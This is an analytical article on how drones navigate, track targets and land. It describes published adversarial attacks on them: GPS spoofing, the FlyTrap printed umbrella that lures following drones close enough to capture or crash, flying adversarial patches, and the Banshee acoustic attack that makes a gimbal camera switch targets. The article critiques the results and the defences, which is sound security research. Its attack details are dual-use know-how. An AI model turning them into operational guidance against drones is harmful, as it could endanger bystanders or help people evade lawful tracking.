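# Attacks on the navigation and tracking of civilian and military drones

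## How drones find their way, follow a target and land

A drone, or unmanned aircraft, flies without a pilot on board. A person may direct it over a radio link, but on nearly every current model, software controls the flight from moment to moment and relies entirely on sensor data. An adversarial attack exploits this dependence by giving an automatic system input designed to make it perceive or decide wrongly. The drone stays in working order, and every component may function correctly, but it flies to the wrong place, follows the wrong person or lands where it should not.

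The simplest examples come from satellite navigation, which computes a drone's position from the timed radio signals of satellites such as GPS or Galileo. Jamming drowns out the genuine signals with noise, so the receiver cannot compute a position, called a fix. Spoofing sends counterfeit signals that the receiver accepts as genuine, so it computes a false fix. The difference between a missing reading and a wrong one also matters for every other sensor on board.

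How much a drone does on its own depends partly on its job. In 2026 a filming drone typically follows a person unaided once its user has selected one. US police departments already track individuals with drones that can do this, according to *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a study of drones that follow people. Most police and border drones, though, still have a remote pilot who decides where to look. Delivery drones and many drones that inspect structures such as power lines fly planned routes on their own while a person supervises, often beyond visual line of sight (too far away for the operator to see the drone directly). Military reconnaissance drones hold their routes automatically while people choose what to watch. Strike drones range from small craft that a pilot flies by video to long-range types that follow a programmed route with nobody at the controls. Some strike drones,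 and some interceptors that bring down other drones, have terminal guidance, which automatically steers a weapon towards its target in the last part of the flight. Automation differs a good deal between models that do the same job, so these descriptions are approximate.

### The sensors, from take-off to cruise

A small four-rotor drone might lift off, fly to a work site, follow a person there and return to land. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, can't start navigating without data from inertial sensors, a source of heading (usually a magnetometer, an electronic compass) and a source of height. Inertial sensors measure rotation or acceleration, which the drone uses to estimate its motion. These sensors matter most in the first seconds of the climb, because a four-rotor drone tips over unless software corrects its tilt many times a second.

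A barometer infers height from air pressure, so its reading drifts as the weather changes. PX4 corrects this drift using height from the satellite receiver when available, so the barometer is not a fully independent check on satellite height. Near the ground, rotor downwash also disturbs the barometer's reading, so PX4 can use a rangefinder, which measures the distance straight down, while the drone is low and slow. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and a scanning lidar can map the surfaces around the drone.

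In flight, the satellite receiver supplies position and velocity, and on most outdoor flights it is the only equipment on board that locates the drone on a map. A camera can partly replace it. Visual odometry estimates the drone's movement from changes between successive camera images, while optical flow, a simpler related method, measures how fast the ground passes beneath the drone. PX4 accepts optical flow only alongside valid rangefinder data, because slow flight near the ground and fast flight high above it can produce the same shift in the image. Both methods measure movement from a starting point, so any error in that point carries over into later position estimates.

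### One position from many readings

An autopilot can estimate a drone's position from inertial sensors alone by adding up the accelerations to get speed and the speeds to get position, but small errors add up too. According to *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, the guide to ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, the result is useless after only a few seconds. Both autopilots therefore use an estimator called an extended Kalman filter. It predicts the drone's position from the inertial data, then moves the prediction part of the way towards each measurement that arrives from another sensor.

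In one dimension the arithmetic is short. Let x be the predicted position and P its variance (the square of its expected error), and let z be the satellite reading with variance R. Engineers call the gap z − x the innovation. The new estimate is

x + K(z − x), with K = P / (P + R).

Suppose the prediction puts the drone 100 m along a line, give or take 2 m, and the satellite reading puts it at 103 m, give or take 1 m. Then K is 2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8, and the estimate moves to 102.4 m. PX4 estimates 24 quantities at once this way, including orientation, velocity, position, sensor errors and wind.

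In the formula, a smaller R gives a reading more influence over the estimate, even if the reading is false. This is dangerous because a counterfeit satellite signal can produce a fix that appears to be excellent. To guard against bad readings, the filter also calculates the expected size of the innovation (here about 2.2 m, the square root of P + R) and rejects readings that differ from the prediction by more than a set multiple of that size. This check is a simple anomaly detector, meaning software that raises an alarm when sensor data disagree with what the drone's motion should produce.

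A measurement can disagree with the filter's prediction and still be correct, however. In an example from PX4, a drone climbs a slope at constant height above the ground. The rangefinder correctly measures no change and the accelerometers correctly measure a climb, but the filter may reject the rangefinder. The prediction can also be wrong. It comes from the inertial sensors, so bad inertial data can produce large innovations for all the other measurements at once, as ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* warns.

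According to PX4's documentation, its default set-up, which runs a single filter and switches automatically between sensors, protects against some failures, such as loss of data, but not against data too inaccurate for the filter and control loops to absorb. An operator can instead run several filters in parallel, each using a different pairing of inertial sensor and magnetometer, and the software selects the most consistent one. This catches a faulty gyroscope but provides no independent check on the satellite fix, because the pairings do not vary the satellite receiver.

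If the filter keeps rejecting the satellite data and the drone has no other source of position, PX4 by default eventually resets its estimate to the satellite position, on the assumption that satellite navigation is generally reliable. This corrects an estimate that has drifted, but if the satellite data are false, the drone adopts the false position. PX4 also offers a stricter mode for places where the signal may stay bad indefinitely, which avoids such resets while the drone has other position or velocity data. Neither mode can detect a signal that was already false at switch-on, because the software has nothing to compare it with, so the operator has to notice that the map shows the wrong place. Makers such as DJI keep their software closed, so this account describes a common design and not the settings of any particular consumer drone.

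### From position to motor commands

The estimate feeds a chain of control loops, described in PX4's *Controller Diagrams*. The outer loop compares the estimated position with the desired position and commands a velocity roughly proportional to the difference. The next stage compares that velocity with the estimated one and commands an acceleration, which the software converts into a tilt and an amount of thrust. The inner loop compares the actual tilt and rate of rotation with the commanded ones and adjusts the motors. A fixed-wing drone also steers by the estimate, but it uses the throttle to control total energy and pitch to trade height for speed.

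Suppose the position estimate equals the true position plus an error e. The outer loop stops commanding movement when the estimate matches the target, which leaves the drone at the target minus e. If a hovering drone's estimate shifts 30 m east, the drone flies 30 m west and hovers there. The inner loop keeps it steady throughout, so the flight can look normal from the ground.

The software can detect a missing reading and start an emergency procedure, but a false reading that passes its checks does not trigger one. False gyroscope data reach the inner control loop directly, so they are more likely to crash the drone than to send it off course.

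### Following a target

At the work site, the drone switches to target tracking, in which software finds a chosen person or object in each new camera image. The camera usually hangs on a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps it steady. A gyroscope in the camera housing senses unwanted rotation, and small motors turn the camera the other way (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026, *Banshee*).

The user picks the target, and the software stores that piece of the image as a reference. In each later image a neural network searches for whatever matches the reference best. Xie and colleagues write the step as a function F that takes the new image and the reference and returns a list of proposals, each of the form

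(cx, cy, w, h, score).

The first four numbers give the centre, width and height of a bounding box, the rectangle that tracking software draws around what it identifies as the target. The fifth is a confidence score, and the software selects the proposal with the highest score. Because the score only ranks candidates within one image, the selected candidate may not be the right person.

The drone then turns, moves sideways or changes height to keep the box in the middle of the image, and moves forwards or backwards to keep it the same size as in the reference. According to Xie and colleagues, most systems in use judge distance from this flat rectangle alone, so a pattern that shrinks the box can make the drone fly closer.

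Trackers that follow a single object rely mainly on its appearance. Trackers that follow several objects at once, for surveillance or to avoid obstacles, rely more on how each one moves. Li and colleagues point out that both kinds assume smooth motion, with an object shifting only a little from one image to the next. More robust methods exist, but many need more computing power than a small drone has.

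Here too, an unnoticed error is worse than an obvious failure. If the tracker loses its target, the operator can select it again, but if the tracking box has slid onto someone else, the drone keeps following that person and nothing prompts the operator to check.

### Landing

Satellite navigation brings a drone back near its landing pad. PX4's *Precision Landing* gives the GPS error as up to several metres, compared with roughly 10 cm for a drone that homes in on an infrared beacon. A drone can also use a camera to recognise a printed marker instead of a beacon. According to ArduPilot's *Precision Landing and Loiter*, measurements of the landing target override the satellite-based target on the final approach in ArduPilot, so the part of the flight with the least room for error depends on a different sensor from the rest.

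PX4 divides the landing into three phases. The drone first moves horizontally until it is above the target, then descends while staying centred on it. If it loses sight of the target in either phase, it climbs and searches, or lands normally where it is, depending on the setting. In the last phase, by default the final 10 cm, it keeps descending even if it loses sight of the target. A drone with no marked pad, for instance in an emergency, has to find a clear, level patch of ground, which software can pick from camera images or a lidar map.

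A drone needs a separate detector for touchdown because it will fall if its motors stop too early and may tip over if they keep running. The detector described in PX4's *Land Detector Configuration* has three stages with progressively tighter conditions, each of which must hold for 300 milliseconds. In the first stage, the drone must show no vertical or horizontal movement and need little thrust; if it has a rangefinder, the ground must be less than a metre away. In the second, it must also have stopped rotating, need even less thrust and show no sign of free fall. The software can then cut thrust to zero, and after the last stage it switches the motors off. If the drone lacks the sensor to check a condition, the software treats that condition as met. An ordinary configuration error, such as the wrong value for hover thrust, can make a descending drone register ground contact in mid-air and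 twitch as motor thrust drops and recovers.

### Fail-safe responses

When a drone's software detects a fault, such as a lost radio link or a lost position, the drone carries out a fail-safe response. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* ranks these responses from least to most severe: warn the operator, hold position, return to the starting point, land on the spot, stop the motors, and terminate the flight, which shuts down all control and may release a parachute. For most faults, the drone first holds position briefly so the operator can step in. If several faults coincide, the drone carries out the most severe response.

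Holding position drains the battery and keeps the drone near whatever caused the trouble, and if its position fix is false, it does not actually stay in place. Returning requires a valid current position and a valid starting point; with a false fix, the drone flies to the wrong place. Landing brings it down on whatever is below, which may be a road, water, a crowd or, in war, enemy territory. Stopping the motors makes it fall. According to ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration*, a drone cannot recover once termination has begun, so a false alarm can destroy the aircraft and injure someone below.

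If a multi-rotor loses its position estimate during automatic flight, PX4 tries to return it, then to land it, and finally lowers it without a position estimate, so the wind can carry it sideways during the descent. When a pilot is flying by hand, the drone still holds its height but can drift, which is manageable in plain view and much harder to handle beyond visual line of sight. A geofence, a virtual boundary that triggers a response when the drone crosses it, is not a separate safeguard against spoofing, because PX4 can check the boundary against either the estimated position or the satellite receiver's position, and a false fix can corrupt both.

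### How researchers build and test attacks

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to mislead an image-recognition model when it appears in the camera's view. How well it works depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box attacks as those made with full knowledge of the model, including its training data and architecture. Black-box attacks are made with little or no such knowledge, though the attacker may be able to submit inputs and observe the results. Grey-box attacks fall in between. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and values white-box attacks mainly as a worst-case test. The distinction is less firm for consumer drones because, as Xie and colleagues argue, an attacker can buy the same type of drone and reverse-engineer it.

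An attack transfers if it was built against one model and also works on another. Researchers who cannot inspect a commercial tracker build their attack against an openly available substitute and test whether it transfers. This is often the most important test of an attack, because a perfect score against a model whose parameters the researchers all knew is weak evidence that the attack would work on a drone sold in shops.

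Tests can also be open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test uses fixed recordings, so the tracker's mistakes don't affect what it receives next. In a closed-loop test, the drone's reaction to false input changes what it senses next. This can strengthen an attack if each wrong movement brings the drone nearer to the false input, or end it if the movement takes that input out of view. A closed-loop test doesn't require a real flight. Li and colleagues first ran theirs in a simulator with the PX4 flight software, then attacked a commercial drone in the air.

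## A printed umbrella that draws following drones closer

In February 2026, Xie and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, presented FlyTrap, an attack on drones that estimate a person's distance from the size of the bounding box. The person being followed opens an umbrella printed with a computed pattern and points it at the camera. The tracker draws its box around a small part of the umbrella. The control software responds to the small box as if the person had moved away, so the drone flies forward to restore the usual distance and ends up too close.

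Most other attacks on trackers make the software lose its target or, like the sound-based Banshee attack, follow something else. A drone can recover from losing its target more easily than from coming within a few metres of an attacker, who can then net it, knock it down, read its flight logs or take it apart to study the software. Some attacks on sensors also work only at short range, and Xie and colleagues treat bringing the drone into that range as a goal in itself.

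Control software generally acts on a tracking result only if its confidence score is high, so a pattern that merely confuses the tracker would probably end the pursuit. FlyTrap's patterns have to shrink the box while keeping the score high.

### From a small box to a short distance

The size of the effect follows from the pinhole camera model, which treats a camera as a box that light enters through a single point. An object of real length s at distance d produces an image of length

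p = f × s / d,

where f is the focal length. Doubling the distance halves the image.

Suppose the user selects a person of length s_h at distance d₀. The tracker stores a box of length f × s_h / d₀, and the drone then moves so as to keep the box at that length. The person opens an umbrella of length s_u, and the tracker's box covers only a fraction r of it, so at distance d the box has length r × f × s_u / d. The drone advances until this equals the stored length:

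r × f × s_u / d = f × s_h / d₀, which gives d = r × (s_u / s_h) × d₀.

The focal length cancels as long as the camera doesn't zoom. If the umbrella and the person are the same size, a box half its correct length brings the drone from 12 m away to 6 m.

Xie and colleagues define r, their "shrink rate", as the area of the box divided by the visible area of the umbrella, but in the proof they use it as a ratio of lengths. A box with half the umbrella's area has about 71% of its length, which would bring the drone from 12 m to 8.5 m. To bring it to 6 m, the box would need a quarter of the umbrella's area. Their remark that a shrink rate of 0.5 halves the tracking distance overstates the effect if r means area, as it does in their video tests. The distances they measured with real drones do not depend on the definition.

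By the same formula, shrinking the box once isn't enough to cause a collision. If the box always covers half the length of the umbrella, a drone that starts at 12 m stops at 6 m, where the box is back to its stored size. To bring the drone within half a metre, the box would have to shrink to one twenty-fourth of its proper length. Xie and colleagues therefore simulated the umbrella at a series of decreasing distances and computed some of their patterns to work at every stage of the approach. When they filmed the printed umbrellas with a phone, the box with these patterns shrank further relative to the umbrella as the phone came closer. With patterns computed for no simulated approach, the tracker stayed locked on one fixed area and the ratio hardly changed.

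### Flying patches and other forerunners

Researchers had previously misled trackers with television screens, projectors and sheets of printed paper. Xie and colleagues argue that none of these suits outdoor use against a drone, because a screen is awkward to carry, a projector needs a nearby flat surface and the right light, and a small printed sheet is barely visible from the air. The systems attacked in the earlier work also did not control their distance from what they tracked, so tracking errors did not make them move.

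In the closest precedent, *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues in Germany proposed putting the pattern on a second drone. They attacked a neural network that estimates where a person stands relative to a very small indoor drone. The drone uses this estimate to choose its next position, so an attacker who controls the estimate can in principle steer the drone. They computed the pattern together with the places in the image where it should appear, and the second drone would carry it to those places. They tested the method only on stored images and left flight tests for later.

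The flights followed within months. Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023), in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, mounted two patches on an attacking drone and tried to pull a person-following drone along a smooth curve that ranged half a metre to either side. When only the attacker was in view, the drone was off the curve by 0.47 m on average. When a person was also present, the error was 0.34 m, but in the second half of that flight the person drew the drone away from the attacker, and the person's path happened to lie close to the curve. In a comparison flight with no attacker, the drone followed a person and was off the curve by 0.57 m.

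Those errors are large for a path one metre wide, and the gap between 0.57 m and 0.47 m is weak evidence of control. The flights do show that a patch in the air can distract a drone from the person it should follow, but the patch's drag kept the attacking drone from flying fast. The attack was white-box, against a network whose parameters anyone can download, so it provides little evidence about drones on sale. The umbrella avoids the drag problem and needs no second aircraft, but it allows much less steering, since it can only draw the drone towards whoever holds it.

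### Tests against known trackers

Xie and colleagues first tested the patterns on recorded video, using software to paste them onto an umbrella that a person was holding. The recordings showed four people in six places. The researchers attacked four openly available trackers, with full knowledge of each. They measured the share of frames in which the tracker drew a small box inside the umbrella with high confidence, averaged over a range of strict and lenient thresholds.

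The baseline was an ordinary photograph of the person being followed, printed small on the umbrella. Its average score was 36.0%, compared with 33.9% for patterns computed without the simulated approach and 53.6% for patterns computed with it. Against one of the four trackers, the photograph scored slightly higher than the best pattern. Part of the weakness, then, is that a tracker looking for something that resembles the target will accept a smaller picture of the target, and an attacker can exploit this without any knowledge of the neural network.

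The computed patterns had a clearer advantage when neither the person nor the place had appeared in the training videos. The photograph's score fell to 12.6%, and the patterns' score fell to 34.0%. The computation therefore helps an attacker more when anyone must be able to use the umbrella anywhere than when the attacker knows who will hold it and where. In another recording, a second person walked close by, and the box stayed on the umbrella. That was a single staged case, but it fits how these trackers search only the area around the previous box.

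The paper's headline figure, a 100% success rate, comes from the physical white-box test. Xie and colleagues built a drone with its own camera and tracking software but did not fly it, both for safety and to make distances easier to measure. Instead, an experimenter carried it forward by hand until the box had returned to its original size. They tested each of six patterns from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 m, with a person and a place from the training videos. Only the two patterns optimised for an approaching drone brought it to within 0.5 m, and they did so in every trial.

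The formula predicts that contrast, which is the most informative result of the test. The success rates at longer distances are less informative because the criterion for capture with a net was a final distance of 9 m or less, and if the starting points were evenly spaced, four of the seven already met it before the umbrella opened. Carrying the drone by hand also leaves out the effects of flight. A flying drone's momentum might take it past the point where the box looks right, which would help the attacker, or its software might reject a sudden approach, which would not. The test establishes that the tracker's error persists throughout the approach when a person moves the drone in place of the control loop.

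### Three drones from the shops

The video tests suggested that the patterns were unlikely to work on commercial drones, because they transferred poorly between trackers. When Xie and colleagues tested patterns built against one tracker on the others, the average score was 4.0% for patterns computed with the simulated approach and 13.1% for those computed without it. The best single pattern averaged 18.2%. It looks roughly like a standing person, which may be why it transfers better to other trackers. The patterns that work at every distance seem to depend more on the details of one network.

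They then bought three consumer drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, and flew each ten times against the umbrellas. Xie told Military.com, in *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026), that the team picked these models because they were the state of the art in the consumer market and had significant market share. Only the umbrella with the person-like pattern worked, and it worked on all three drones. The last column of the table applies the formula above to an umbrella and a person of equal size.

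| Drone | Starting distance | Distance reached | Share of ten flights | Box length needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 9 m or less | 60% | 3/4 of normal |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 m or less | 30% | 1/2 of normal |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 0.5 m or less (crash) | 0% | 1/24 of normal |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | 0.5 m or less (crash) | 60% | 1/4 of normal |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | 0.5 m or less (crash) | 80% | 1/4 of normal |

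The tests used real flights of unmodified products and had sensible controls. A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten tries, so hiding the person behind an umbrella isn't enough. Another printed pattern with a very similar spread of light and dark also failed, so brightness doesn't explain the result. A recording of the DJI controller's screen shows the tracking box settling on a small part of the umbrella. In the flight shown on Xie and colleagues' conference poster, the drone sank from 7.3 m to 5.3 m and was moving forward at 5 m per second by the last reading.

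With only ten flights, six successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. An observer estimated the distances by walking beside the drone along marks on the ground. The 60% for the Mini 4 Pro is the share of flights that ended within range of a net rather than the share of captures, although the team did film one capture from start to finish. The crash figures are based on a distance of half a metre, which is close enough for the person to hit the drone with the umbrella, as happened in the filmed HoverAir example.

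The two smaller drones, the Neo and the HoverAir, crashed, but the Mini 4 Pro never did. Xie and colleagues suspect that the smaller drones lack checks on the state of the tracker that the more advanced model has. They may be right, but they had no access to the software, and the difference in distance is a simpler possible explanation. The small drones follow from about 2 m, so a box a quarter of its normal length is enough to bring them within reach. The Mini 4 Pro started at 12 m and would have needed a far smaller box, which the person-like pattern was not designed to produce. Testing all three drones from the same starting distance could help distinguish between the two explanations.

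The umbrella that drew the hand-carried drone to half a metre was also different from the one that fooled the commercial drones. Xie and colleagues did not set out to test the first design on commercial drones, and they acknowledge a trade-off between continuing to draw a drone closer and working on tracking models the pattern was not designed against. Nobody has yet shown a pattern that does both. The team expects that reverse engineering or known methods for improving transfer between models could make one possible.

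To test whether bystanders would notice, the team also showed 200 people in the United States a video of someone with an umbrella in a crowd on a dry day. The umbrella went unnoticed by 116 of them, while 19 paid it special attention, and 158 said that using one in dry weather was not abnormal. When the respondents picked the most suspicious of nine umbrellas, ten chose the FlyTrap pattern, and three thought that someone could use it for something illegal. It tied for third most eye-catching. The survey supports the modest claim that passers-by would not object, but it did not include police drone pilots, who would be watching the umbrella through the camera and could see their own aircraft closing in.

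### Why the obvious defences fall short

One family of defences checks whether the tracker's output is consistent with other evidence. Xie and colleagues tested one that raises an alarm if the shape and movement of the tracker's box over the last ten images don't resemble a pedestrian's. It caught 60.7% of ordinary FlyTrap attacks, with a false-alarm rate of only 0.7% on normal tracking. When they adapted the patterns to this check, it caught 2.8%. A defence can therefore seem much better than it is if it hasn't been tested against an attacker who knows about it.

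Another check compares the box with the results of a separate person detector and with the person's estimated posture. Its alarm rate was 88.8% for unadapted patterns, 52.4% for adapted ones and 66.3% for ordinary umbrellas, so it would often raise false alarms in rain. A check on the smoothness of the drone's own motion did worse. In a simulator, it missed the attack at every setting, including settings at which normal following triggered it. The check was designed to catch the jumpier errors of object detectors, but trackers change their output gradually, so an attack on one produces fairly smooth flight.

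All of these results come from recordings or simulation, and the adapted patterns relied on full knowledge of the trackers. To fool a commercial drone that has such a check, an attacker would need a pattern that works on an unknown tracker and evades the check. Xie and colleagues did not attempt that on a product. The checks may work better in practice than one would expect from the 2.8% figure, though it would be unwise to rely on that.

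The other standard approach is to make the neural network harder to fool. Adversarial training includes attacked images in the training data so that the network learns to resist them. Certified robustness proves that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the output by more than a stated amount. Researchers have developed both mainly for classification, where the output is a label such as "person" or "car" and a defence succeeds if the label stays right. A tracker outputs a box, which also depends on where the previous box was. FlyTrap can work without causing a wrong label, since a small box on the umbrella may still count as a person. A useful guarantee would have to limit the error in the box's size over a whole sequence of images. Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training or certified method made for trackers that follow a single object.

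Filtering the image before it reaches the tracker helps little, because the team computed its patterns to survive changes in angle, brightness and colour. The team mentions one 2020 defence built for trackers, which cleans each image by repeated calculation. But it targets small changes to individual pixels and is too slow for a drone, which loses its target more easily if the tracker falls behind.

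A more promising defence may be to estimate distance without relying on the box. On level ground, a drone that knows its height can work out how far away a person is from the angle at which it looks down. From a height of 7 m, someone 10 m away along the ground appears about 35 degrees below the horizontal, and someone 20 m away about 19 degrees. A printed pattern can halve the box, but it can't move the umbrella to where a more distant person would appear in the image. Slopes and errors in height would upset the calculation, and the method would need to be tested against an attacker who knows how it works. A rangefinder or a second camera could measure the distance directly. Even a fixed minimum distance would prevent most collisions, although it would not keep a drone out of range of a net.

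The team reported the weakness to DJI and the maker of the HoverAir before publishing. DJI confirmed to Military.com that it had received the findings but declined to comment on the uses described, saying its products are not for military purposes. The press coverage includes no response from the HoverAir's maker and no report of a fix from either company. The researchers list a defence against this kind of attack among their future plans on their conference poster.

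### Police, border and filming drones

Bell (2026), in *UC Irvine researchers expose critical security vulnerability in autonomous drones*, announced the work for the university and described it as potentially far-reaching. Much of the coverage has centred on police and border patrols. Magill (2026), in *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own*, notes that US federal agencies extensively use target-tracking drones to follow migrants and drug smugglers in border regions. People who want to escape a drone have a motive to use FlyTrap, and they are already in the drone's view. Capturing a police drone could end the pursuit and expose the drone's flight records and software.

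None of the three drones tested was a police model, however, and the attack depends heavily on distance. Consumer drones usually follow people from within 20 m. In the phone recordings, the effect held up to that distance and for some patterns appeared to last to 30 or 40 m. Xie and colleagues cite police drones that can read a number plate from about 250 m with a powerful zoom. A zoom lens might make the pattern large enough in the image to work from there, but halving the length of the tracking box would bring such a drone only to 125 m, far beyond the range of any net. If the software restores the size of the box by zooming in, the drone need not move. Most police and border drones also have a pilot who can take over. A small drone that follows a suspect closely and automatically is at much greater risk than one that watches from high up, and more police drones may follow suspects this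 way as forces hand more of the flying to software.

Heise online's *FlyTrap disables autonomous targeting drones with an umbrella* reports that the researchers advise against using camera-tracking drones for police and security work in public places. The paper's conclusion only calls for more research and attention. On the evidence so far, a police force could reasonably require an independent distance measurement and a pilot who is watching before it lets a drone follow someone closely.

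Filming drones are the easiest to affect but probably the least likely to be attacked. The Neo and the HoverAir follow from 2 m, often with nobody at the controls, and they crashed in most of the flights. But in every product test the drone was following the person who held the umbrella, and in ordinary use it follows its owner. An outsider would need a different attack, one that first made the tracker switch from the owner to the umbrella. Owners have a more practical reason to worry, because a light drone can fly at someone's head if its software gets a bounding box wrong. A print on a coat or a poster might conceivably cause a milder form of the same error by accident.

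### Self-defence against a stalker's drone

Stalkers can also use the automatic following that helps film-makers. Xie and colleagues point out that someone being followed by a drone without their consent could use FlyTrap to capture it, identify the pilot and recover flight logs as evidence. They still call the technique an "attack" but stress that the attacker may only want privacy and safety. Alfred Chen, who led the team, called the discovery "a double-edged sword" in an interview with Magill and said it could lead to products for people at risk of stalking by drone.

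The tests support this idea to a limited extent. They used the kind of cheap consumer drone that a stalker might well buy, at the distances from which such drones follow people. But the victim would have to notice the drone and have the right umbrella at hand, and the pattern would have to work on that model. The stalker would also have to be using automatic tracking, because the pattern does not affect a pilot steering by hand. The method works by bringing the drone closer, and Xie and colleagues report that their tests sometimes ended in high-speed collisions, a serious drawback for someone already frightened of the drone. With the Mini 4 Pro, the victim would still need a net once the umbrella had drawn it in.

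The argument is much weaker for drones that carry explosives, which the paper also lists among the harmful uses that might justify such a defence. A drone built to hit the person it tracks will approach anyway, so drawing it in faster protects nobody. A useful defence would make the drone miss or lose its target, as with patches that hide vehicles from a camera.

Both suspects and stalking victims can use the umbrella, which complicates drone makers' decision to repair the flaw in consumer models. Software can't distinguish the two groups by the umbrella, so an update that protects a police drone also protects a stalker's drone of the same model. The case for the repair is still good, because the flaw can injure people and the umbrella is unreliable protection. Measures that don't depend on a fault in the tracker, such as a reliable way to find out who is flying the drone, would serve victims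 better.

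## Sound that makes a drone follow the wrong target

Banshee uses sound to move a drone's camera. Li and colleagues, at the University of Michigan and the University of Arizona, presented the attack at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. The sound disturbs the gyroscope that steadies the camera, so the view drifts and the tracking box settles on another person or car while the drone keeps flying normally. FlyTrap instead uses an umbrella to change what the camera sees. Earlier acoustic attacks on drones mostly aimed to make them fall, and researchers have designed most defences since then to keep them in the air.

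### Earlier attacks and recovery methods

Small drones usually measure rotation with a gyroscope on a chip. Inside it, a tiny mass on springs vibrates in one direction. When the chip turns, the mass also swings slightly sideways, and the chip calculates the rotation from the size of that swing. Sound of the right pitch can also shake the mass sideways, which makes the chip report a rotation that isn't happening.

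Son, Shin and colleagues (2015) showed in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* that sound can make a drone crash by disturbing its gyroscope. They tested 15 types of gyroscope and found seven that responded strongly to sound. They mounted a small speaker 10 cm from the gyroscope on each of two home-built drones. One drone lost control and crashed in all 20 attempts. Its software used the false readings without checking them, so the motor commands swung between their upper and lower limits. The other drone kept flying because sound disturbed its gyroscope only around the vertical axis, and a magnetometer also measured its heading. The researchers calculated that a much stronger sound source could work from tens of metres away, but they did not test one.

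A single steady tone makes a drone's gyroscope reading swing between positive and negative, which disables the drone but does not let the attacker steer it (*Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, 2019). Jeong, Kim and colleagues argued in *Un-Rocking Drones* (2023) that steering a flying drone through its gyroscope would be extremely difficult. Flight software acts mainly on slow changes. The narrow range of pitches to which a gyroscope responds also shifts with temperature and age, so a signal prepared on a stationary drone would probably miss it in the air.

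Recovery methods are meant to keep the drone flying without the sensor under attack. *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Kate and colleagues, 2020) proposed "software sensors", which predict what each real sensor should read and can replace it. But predictions drift when nothing corrects them, and Jeong and colleagues judged that the sensor recovery available in 2023 lasted only a few seconds.

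One defense is to clean the false sensor readings with a neural network trained to remove noise. This worked well on recorded data. In a live test with a real flight controller connected to a simulated drone, the drone completed its route with cleaned accelerometer data but crashed with cleaned gyroscope data. The flight software could tolerate a delay of 24 milliseconds in gyroscope readings, but sending the data to the computer that cleaned them took about 30 milliseconds.

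Two systems from 2025 work without cleaning the false sensor readings. *VIMU* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) predicts the drone's motion from its motor commands and holds incoming sensor data in a short queue, so that a check can catch false data before they affect the position estimate. *MARS* (Meng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adds sensors that measure how fast the propellers turn. The software combines these speeds with position and compass heading to estimate the drone's tilt without any inertial sensor. The estimate gets worse as the drone's movements become more abrupt, so after an alarm the drone brakes and hovers before it resumes its mission. Meng and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on real drones, and report that the drones survived attacks and completed their missions.

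That recovery still needs a trustworthy position, which outdoors usually comes from satellites. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) warns that checks between sensors fail when an attacker falsifies several of them consistently. The recovery methods are also based on the assumption that a successful attack stops a drone from flying properly, but a drone attacked with Banshee still flies normally.

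### How a false rotation becomes a wrong target

Banshee disturbs the gyroscope in the camera housing, so the gimbal corrects for a turn that never happened. If the false reading swung evenly between left and right, the camera would only rock and return to its original view. Li and colleagues therefore adjust the sound during the attack, in response to the camera's actual movement, so that the errors add up in one direction. Jeong and colleagues had considered an attacker who prepares everything in advance on a stationary drone. Correcting the sound during the attack is easier, but only if the attacker can observe its effect.

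Next, the drifting view has to mislead the tracker, which expects its target near the last known position. Suppose that two people are an angle g apart as the camera sees them, the view turns at a speed ω, and the camera takes f images a second. Between two images, everything in view shifts by ω/f. A tracker that simply chose whoever was nearest to the old position would switch to the second person when

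ω / f > g / 2,

provided that the second person stands on the side from which the view brings them towards the old position.

Two people standing 1.5 m apart and 15 m from the camera are about 5.7° apart, so the limit is half that, about 2.9° per image. In the simulation, the faster-turning axis of one gimbal reached 135° per second. At 30 images a second, the view shifts 4.5° per image, which leaves the right person 4.5° from the old position and the wrong one only 1.2° away. At 60 images a second, the shift is 2.2°, and the right person is still the nearer of the two. Real trackers are more complicated, but Li and colleagues also found that switching was less frequent at 60 images a second, especially with trackers that rely on appearance.

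A higher frame rate is an attractive defence because the drone does not have to recognise an attack, but it does need a faster computer. According to the speeds Li and colleagues list, only the simplest of their five trackers can process 60 images a second.

### Five trackers in simulation

Li and colleagues measured how two commercial gimbals, one from an industrial drone and one from a consumer drone, respond to sound, and then reproduced the false movements in simulation. For the consumer gimbal, they measured which sounds had an effect but chose the strength of the response rather than measuring it, so the results for that gimbal have less evidence behind them.

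Each case had 108 trials, half with pedestrians and half with cars. The scene contained only the target and one other person or car, with the pedestrians 1–2 m apart and the cars in neighbouring lanes. The drone flew 10 m above the pedestrians and 25 m above the cars. A switch counted only if the box covered the centre of the wrong target for at least ten images in a row and stayed with it until the end.

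On average, the tracker switched targets in 75.0% of trials and either switched or lost its target in 93.6%. The table lists the industrial gimbal first and the consumer gimbal second.

| Tracker | What it relies on | Switched without attack (calm / windy) | Switched under attack | Switched or lost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | Motion | 11.1% / 0% | 59.3% / 55.6% | 94.4% / 96.3% |
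| UCMCTrack | Motion, corrected for camera movement | 0% / 6% | 68.5% / 61.1% | 92.6% / 87.0% |
| KCF | Appearance | 0% / 17.6% | 70.3% / 72.2% | 94.4% / 87.5% |
| SiamRPN | Appearance, using a neural network | 0% / 0% | 83.3% / 90.2% | 88.9% / 93.1% |
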